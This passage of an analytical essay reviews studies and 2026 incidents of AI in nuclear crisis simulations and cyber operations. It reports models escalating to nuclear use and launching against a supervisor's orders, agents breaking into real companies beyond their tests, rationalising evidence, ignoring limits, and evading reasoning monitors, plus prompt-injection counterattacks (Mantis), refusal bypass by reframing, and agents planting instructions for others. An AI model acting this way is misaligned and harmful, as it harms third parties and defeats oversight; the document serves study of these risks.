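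GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only ten and nine actions, respectively. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

Describing every simulated adviser as a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. However, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. The models also chose more aggressive actions when they first wrote out a discussion among the advisers. A government could not have made these models cautious just by describing the advisers as pacifists, and even an instruction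 to avoid escalation could backfire if it ranked below other priorities.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

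Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Share of appearances in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were simulated accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and GPT-5.2 had actually chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose its all-out war by the fourth turn. No model ever made a concession, however badly it was losing.

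Time pressure seems to have strongly affected GPT-5.2's decisions. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The result is still worrying for standing authority, because governments grant it for use when time is short.

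### Small changes, different answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of each scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, but the share choosing either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM).

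The answers depended heavily on which country the model was advising. Across models, the nuclear share was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different doctrines. Adding two sentences, one about a threat to the state's survival and one about a possible strategic nuclear strike, increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

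Asking the same question again could also change the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer may misunderstand an ambiguous order, but his superiors can at least ask him beforehand what he thinks it means. The answer from a model this inconsistent would be a poor guide to what it would choose later.

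The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country whose rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Each model answered 30 times for every combination of scenario and language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an explicit order to reason in English raised the English rate to 93 percent, while the same English prompt with an order to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 percent. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every language and scenario.

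Thirty runs are enough to reveal a large difference but too few to show that a model is safe. If a model launches in none of 30 runs, its true launch rate could still be nearly 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a launch, and the result would apply only to the scenario tested.

Other experiments suggest that models' decisions also depend on factors that have little to do with who is guilty. All eight models in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. In *The Prompt War* (2025), domestic support and the chance of victory pushed models towards military intervention more than expected deaths did.

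A model with standing authority would also have to stop when the government withdrew that authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not prevent this. Armies have centuries of practice in preventing such mutiny by human commanders.

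### When the adviser contradicts the evidence

*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, comes closest to testing how models weigh evidence. Tao presented 113 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. The participants estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, then decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

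In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly mild. One group had only these indicators. The other two also had an AI adviser, which estimated a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking. The adviser had been reliable until then for one of these groups, but the other had seen it make an obvious mistake.

Only 8.8 percent of people struck without the adviser, compared with 31.4 percent of those who had the reliable adviser, even though they could see the indicators for themselves. Among people who had watched the adviser fail, 9.1 percent struck. GPT-3.5 struck in nine of ten runs with the reliable adviser and GPT-4 in four of ten, while neither model struck without it.

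Tao attributes this to excessive trust in machines, which also affected Patriot crews. That may be right, but no group received the same advice from a human expert, so the participants might have trusted any confident adviser. Each figure for the models comes from only ten runs, and both models are now old.

In five of its nine strikes, GPT-3.5 wrote that the indicators looked dangerous and did not give the adviser as a reason, although it had never struck on those indicators alone. A judge who relied on the model's stated reasoning would therefore have learned the wrong reason for those strikes.

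Tao also estimated how likely a North Korean launch had to seem before the players struck. The threshold was about 54 percent for GPT-3.5 and about 61 percent for people and GPT-4. Both figures would meet a preponderance standard, but the players were deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike against a country that had not yet attacked.

### The attacker is always known

None of these experiments varied the attacker's identity.

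| Experiment | The suspected party | Did the evidence vary? | Could the player wait or investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | One accused country in the cyberattack scenario, which denies it | No | It could wait, or send a surveillance drone |
| Lamparth and colleagues | China | Only China's intentions varied | It could hold fire and gather intelligence |
| Payne | One known rival | Accidents obscured the rival's intentions | It could hold back for a turn |
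| Jensen and colleagues | At most one other state | No | It could choose not to escalate, but not ask for more information |
| Touchent | One known rival | No | It could pass |
| Tao | North Korea | Yes, on whether an attack was coming | It could decline to strike |

The cyberattack scenario comes closest to a case of uncertain attribution. A technology company and Blue's intelligence agencies find malware at Blue's military bases and blame hackers who they believe work for Green. Green denies the accusation. Rivera and colleagues did not compare this scenario with one in which the evidence was stronger or Green confessed, so the results don't show whether uncertainty made the models more cautious. GPT-4's average escalation score was a little higher than in the neutral scenario (11.83 against 9.78), while GPT-3.5's and Claude 2's were a little lower. These averages cover all eight countries,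 so they don't show how Blue treated Green.

The scoring also made it hard to investigate carefully without being counted as escalating. The drone was Blue's most direct way to learn more, but it counted as non-violent escalation, the same category as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In the Taiwan game, players could choose to gather intelligence, but their first move did not change the information they received for the second.

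There is also little evidence on how models respond to a warning of incoming missiles. *Age of LLM* (2026) put models in a strategy game with hidden information, and 46 matches involved nuclear launches. The game included an early-warning signal, but it worked only if the player could already see an enemy missile silo, and it never went off. No losing model launched preemptively out of fear, which is mildly reassuring, but the models never had to decide whether to believe an alarm.

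The missing test would start with a real attack and several suspects. It could use the earlier example, in which a clue points to country A but B or C might be guilty. Testers would tell the model how strongly each country is suspected at first and how often each one leaves such a clue, then show it the clue. The model could block the attack, strike one of the three countries, pass the decision to a person, or wait for a second clue while the attack does more damage. In some runs, B would have forged the clue.

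The experimenter in this test would know who was guilty and how sure a careful reasoner should be, so the model's decisions could be marked against a right answer, which Jensen and colleagues lacked. The most useful measures would be the probability of guilt at which the model retaliates and the share of its strikes that hit an innocent country. The experimenter could then add a deadline, order the model to deter future attacks, or withdraw its authority halfway through, and see what changed.

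An especially informative variation would keep the probabilities the same and change only the names, so that A is North Korea in one run and Canada in another. If the model strikes North Korea on weaker evidence, it is adding suspicion from its training to the suspicion already included in the briefing's probabilities. There is some reason to expect this. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that in its Napoleonic war games France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game. A model that repeats history in this way might also blame the country that is usually suspected before weighing the clue.

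### Games and real orders

Sceptics point out that no model in these experiments commanded anything. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Such refusals might prevent some disasters, but Touchent got round them by changing the description, and a government that wanted its model to launch could do the same. Rivera and colleagues told each model that its actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Even so, a model may recognise a test and answer differently. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) addresses this possibility.

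A second complaint is that the set-ups encourage violence. Touchent's prompt ruled out retaliation, left out civilians and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. League and Dawson expected nuclear use when they put two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis, but the models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side also received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

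League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so they do not know which difference mattered. To find out, they sensibly propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, changing the objectives and the form of the moves separately. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, also criticise the recent experiments, and suspect that the models learned from texts containing far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

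If the models turn out to escalate because of the objectives they are given, that would mean they have no general tendency toward war. They would still not be much safer as responders, because an order to retaliate is itself an objective, and no government would grant standing authority without such an order.

People escalate too. In the Taiwan game, human teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94 percent of the time, and teams that began by de-escalating turned aggressive 65 percent of the time. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people, so their results cannot show that a model would do worse than a general. Rivera and colleagues argue that people in similar games usually show more caution than their models did, but they are comparing different experiments.

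Copying a model would nevertheless create a risk that appointing another general does not. Only one of about thirty Soviet command centres treated the mistaken alert order of the 1970s as genuine, but thirty copies of the same model might all do so.

### Pledges of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over these decisions when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Theirs was a political statement that didn't define control or give either country a way to check the other.

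In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have barred funding for a system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. The defence act for 2025 instead made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This policy statement is weaker than a funding ban, although a later administration could not ignore it entirely.

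The United Nations General Assembly passed a general resolution on military AI in December 2024, and one on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control a year later. The United States and Russia voted against the second, while many countries without nuclear weapons supported it. Neither resolution is binding on states.

These commitments would rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they would not have ruled out Furtherance, which left the order to a human commander. They also don't specify how sure the person giving the order must be, how long he has to decide, or who tells him which country was responsible. Because they cover only nuclear weapons, a government could keep its promise while letting software order a conventional strike on a nuclear power.

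### Who tells the president

AI could affect a nuclear decision long before anyone considers a launch, by classifying a radar signal, summarising intelligence or naming a suspect. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review partly addressed this by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for carrying it out. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

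*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Agent Network is not evidence that such systems advise on nuclear weapons. Tong Zhao, a nuclear security expert at Princeton University, says in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* that it remains uncertain how far the major powers use AI advice in real military decisions.

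Researchers are also using language models for attribution. *AURA* (2025) analyses evidence from cyberattacks to name the hacking group most likely to be responsible and the country behind it. Because attackers deceive and share methods, *AURA* also reports how often the right group was among the two most plausible, and how often it appeared in any of three attempts. Those measures are reasonable for a tool that helps an investigator list suspects, but they would be poor ones for a government deciding whether to retaliate, which could attack the wrong country if the right group is only second on the list.

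Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a false alarm from a neural network could be devastating because it is so hard to explain how the network reached its conclusion. Petrov could check the computer's warning against the satellite picture, but a president who receives only a percentage and a suspect's name has nothing to check them against, and may have only minutes to ask for more evidence.

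Tao suggests training officers with simulations in which the AI fails badly, since a single failure was enough to bring people's launch rate back to normal. Tao also suggests that a government using several AI systems to assess a threat should train them differently and keep each from seeing the others' conclusions. Otherwise, one system's mistaken warning could spread to the others and reach the president as several separate confirmations.

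## AI agents as attackers and as defenders in computer networks

The models in the war games could only choose moves. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands on a computer, read the results and choose its next step, often for hours without a person involved. In 2026, during training or testing, agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computers of real organisations that nobody had ordered them to attack.

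### Attacks that nobody intended

AI agents make it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. One company may have trained the model, another may run it, and a third may have built the environment it runs in. Motive is also less reliable as evidence of who attacked. Kaspersky's researchers doubted the forged North Korean fingerprint in the Olympic Destroyer malware partly because the motive did not fit, but an agent may choose a victim for a reason investigators would not guess.

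*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises in which Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises.

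Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and broke into the real company's database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter that company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems before it recognised that the company was real and stopped.

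*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that the same fault at Irregular let Meta's Muse Spark into another company's systems. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini cracked one password and found the other credentials in public repositories. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Google said the model stopped each time.

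OpenAI's agents had no open connection. They exploited previously unknown flaws to escape their test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test.

| Attacker and victim | Date of break-in | What the victim noticed | How the source became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models; three organisations | April 2026 onwards | Nothing, at the two that Anthropic could reach | Anthropic searched its test records and notified the victims on 27 July |
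| Gemini; three companies | May 2026 | Not stated | Irregular told Google in late July |
| Muse Spark; one company | Not stated | Not stated | Irregular told Meta |
| OpenAI agent; Australian health statistics portal | 19 June 2026 | Nothing | OpenAI reviewed its records and emailed the agency on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents; Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | The intrusion, within days | The two companies compared evidence on 20 July |

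In most of these cases the victim learned of the attack from the attacker's side. The Australian portal belonged to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the agent had been researching medical spending. OpenAI took 83 days to report the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says OpenAI's email then went unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox for public tip-offs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and ordered investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

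Hugging Face noticed the break-in, but said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it still did not know which model had attacked it. Four days later, while investigating an alarm on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in somebody's account on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. This evidence identified the attacker a week after the break-in ended, but only because OpenAI had kept records and was willing to call Hugging Face.

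### What an immediate counterattack would have hit

A rule of immediate counterattack would have done nothing in the cases where no alarm sounded. At Hugging Face, a counterattack would have had several targets, most of them innocent. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent broke into a container (a walled-off workspace on a shared computer) belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and launched parts of the attack from there. The agents kept stolen material in the account of a stranger whose password had leaked. The hijacked machines at Hugging Face fetched their orders every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own website, so a program that struck back at the source of the orders would have attacked the company it was defending.

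Many of the agents' other workspaces existed only briefly. A counterattack that arrived late might have found nothing there, or found the next customer.

In the Opus 4.7 case, the exercise had a direct internet connection, so a counterattack might have reached the right machines, but it could still have been a serious mistake. Irregular is an Israeli security firm. If the fictional name had matched that of an Iranian company, investigators in Tehran could have correctly traced the intrusion to an Israeli firm running an American model and wrongly concluded that it was an Israeli attack.

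Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access in tests from 25 to 28 July. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to an institute report quoted on Willison's blog (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created a second account to vouch for the first. The attempts failed. If one had succeeded against a foreign ministry, a correct investigation would have traced the attack to a British government office, and Britain would have been responsible for it.

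### Evidence that the target was real

Anthropic's first account, in July, attributed the incidents mainly to a faulty set-up. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they mistook real computers for fake ones. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised this account, because Anthropic had tested how the models handled the evidence and found that they explained away strong signs that their surroundings were real.

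The researchers showed the results from Mythos 5's run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly interpreted the result that way after only 1 percent of its actions. After 72 percent, it attributed the result to the simulation, and after the rest it did not address whether the system was real. At one point it wrote that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". One step later it noted that a real upload would be wrong, then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

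The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies were not told that there was no internet access. A careful reasoner who had been told this should have started out sceptical, but should have become less so as clues to the contrary accumulated, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in which it could have found them. Suppose the instruction makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each independent clue is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven clues, the probability that the surroundings are real is 128/(128 + 99), or 56 percent. After ten, it is 91 percent.

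That calculation fails if the simulation is a perfect copy, because the copy would produce all the same clues as the real internet. After its tests showed that the security certificates were genuine, the unreleased model adopted roughly this theory and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. An analyst convinced that a certain country is behind an attack can hold on to that belief in the same way, by treating any evidence against it as part of the attacker's disguise.

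The researchers replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious program, and added signs that the target was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without them. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

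An evidence threshold may not restrain an agent that revises its confidence when challenged. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. The questioner asked why it was proceeding, since it had said it would not do so against a real target. It replied that 5 percent had been a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent. When the researchers put the same challenge to it at other points, it switched to claiming certainty in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7 percent. An agent with orders to retaliate above 90 percent confidence might similarly raise its estimate to meet the threshold.

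Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It usually identified its target correctly but misjudged its own authority. Asked at various points whether the target was a real company, it answered yes 89 percent of the time, but it also answered 75 percent of the time that it had permission to be there. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, it always answered that nobody had.

New limits also lost their effect quickly, whereas a commander who recalls a bomber expects the order to hold as the crew keeps flying. The researchers inserted a message into the Mythos 5 run restricting the model to the systems named in its task. When the message came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. When the model had taken three more steps since the message, it stopped 40 percent of the time.

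The findings come from a few runs that Anthropic edited and replayed, and language models did much of the scoring. The tests left out the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action in about 30 percent of simulated repeats, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is a fair defence of a coding assistant, but an agent with authority to retaliate would have been told to carry out cyberattacks.

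One change did help a great deal. When the researchers let the unreleased model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, it did so every time within four steps of losing its original target. Designers of an automated responder could likewise make "no justified target" an acceptable result.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the test incidents, the companies could identify the source because they were the source. A year earlier, Anthropic had tried to identify an outside attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in an operation against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic expressed high confidence in that attribution. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were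 doing legitimate testing, so this attack too depended on a model accepting a false description of its situation.

A company that runs a model sees evidence that victims and ordinary investigators do not, including the customer's accounts and the instructions given to the model. This can be better evidence than a fragment of code, which anyone can copy. But anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it privately, in which case no company sees this evidence.

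Outsiders complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing they could check. The report contained no network addresses, code samples or recorded traffic that other defenders could compare with their own logs. Sceptics also asked why Chinese spies would route a secret operation through an American company that monitors its customers, when China has capable models of its own.

The second objection is weaker, because spies use whatever works, and Claude was among the best models for programming. The lack of published evidence matters more. Anthropic may have had excellent reasons for naming China, but another government could not have tested them before acting on the accusation. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic changed its explanation of the July events within two months, even though it had the complete record of what its own models did and wrote.

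To stop the campaign, it closed the accounts and warned the victims. It did not need the attribution for this, because it would have done the same whoever the customers were.

### Defending one's own network at machine speed

Hugging Face argues that defenders need AI to keep up with attackers who have it. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the attacking agents went from running code on one machine to administrative control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face detected them with a system that uses language models to separate serious signals from routine noise. Other agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

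The company took technical countermeasures only inside its own network. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It didn't need to know who the attacker was to do any of this, and most of it would have been more useful sooner. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

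Human reviewers can also be too lenient. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents in a security test, and those on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A program with authority to pause any test that set off such an alarm might have prevented the break-in, though it would also have interrupted some experiments.

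PyPI's security systems needed no such discussion. They removed Mythos 5's package automatically within about an hour.

Tests of automated defenders have mostly concerned finding and repairing software flaws. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, seven automated systems together found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. A bad repair may break the defender's own program but does not harm anyone else's.

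Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on its three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably. The filter it uses for autonomous coding work would have blocked two of the three incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. A supervisor should therefore give more weight to an agent's actions and the raw evidence than to its explanations.

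Automated defences also block people who are not attackers. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's copy of the malicious commands from a real attack. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face does not say how often its detection system raises false alarms.

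Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system watches 10,000 computers and each day flags one healthy machine in 1,000 as compromised. That is ten false alarms a day, or 300 a month. Cutting off each flagged machine for ten minutes would lose 50 hours of computer time a month, which a large company could accept. If the system instead attacked whatever each flagged machine had been communicating with, it would carry out 300 unprovoked attacks a month.

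SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that only the speed and autonomy of the Hugging Face attack were new. It recommends familiar defenses, such as isolating whatever runs code and using credentials that expire quickly. These work however fast the attack is because they are in place before it starts.

Retaliation would have added little. OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials with one another, so disabling one relay would have left the other agents able to continue. A threat of punishment could not have made OpenAI call off its agents on 11 July, because OpenAI did not know they were attacking anyone. Punishment might make AI companies more careful with the next test, but a lawsuit or a fine can do that once the evidence is available.

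The best argument for acting outside one's own network is that a hijacked relay can go on to attack others. The company that hosts the relay can usually shut it down, and a defender's program could send the company the evidence within seconds. The defender would then act directly only if the host refused or did not answer, which is roughly the order Feaver and Geers proposed.

### Turning an attacking model against its owner

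Language models often cannot tell the information they are reading from instructions they should follow, so text hidden in a web page or a file can redirect them. This weakness makes a different kind of counterattack possible. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini et al., 2024) describes Mantis, a defensive system that uses it.

Mantis sets up decoys that look easy to break into. When an AI agent attacks one, the decoy's reply includes instructions meant for the model. In its passive form, Mantis sends the agent on a pointless search that wastes its owner's time and money. In its active form, it gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine. In laboratory experiments, Mantis succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against automated attacks by 2024 language models. Developers have since trained newer models to resist planted instructions, so the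 rate is probably lower now.

The passive form is close to interception, because it affects only an agent that has already broken in. The active form enters someone else's computer. Its one advantage over MonsterMind is that the attacking agent itself carries out the instruction, whereas MonsterMind would have fired back at the apparent source of the traffic. But the agent may be working through a hijacked machine. In the Hugging Face case, the defender could have entered the workspace of Modal's customer.

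Plain notices may achieve part of the same effect without a break-in. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company 69 percent of the time. When Anthropic added a banner to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, this fell to 23 percent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. Hugging Face now has a note for AI agents in the file where websites publish their security contacts, saying that a well-known security test is available elsewhere and that there is "no need to hack us", as Willison records. A notice will not stop an agent whose owner wants the attack, but it might have prevented several of the 2026 accidents.

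Attackers can plant instructions too. During the British tests, Mythos 5 hid commands in a message aimed at other programmers' AI agents, and left a false note telling the next agent that the malicious code had been approved. Willison also quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who warns that agents which pass such messages on could spread them like a worm. A defensive agent has to search what the intruder leaves behind for evidence. If it has authority to strike back, an intruder could leave a file naming a target for it to attack.
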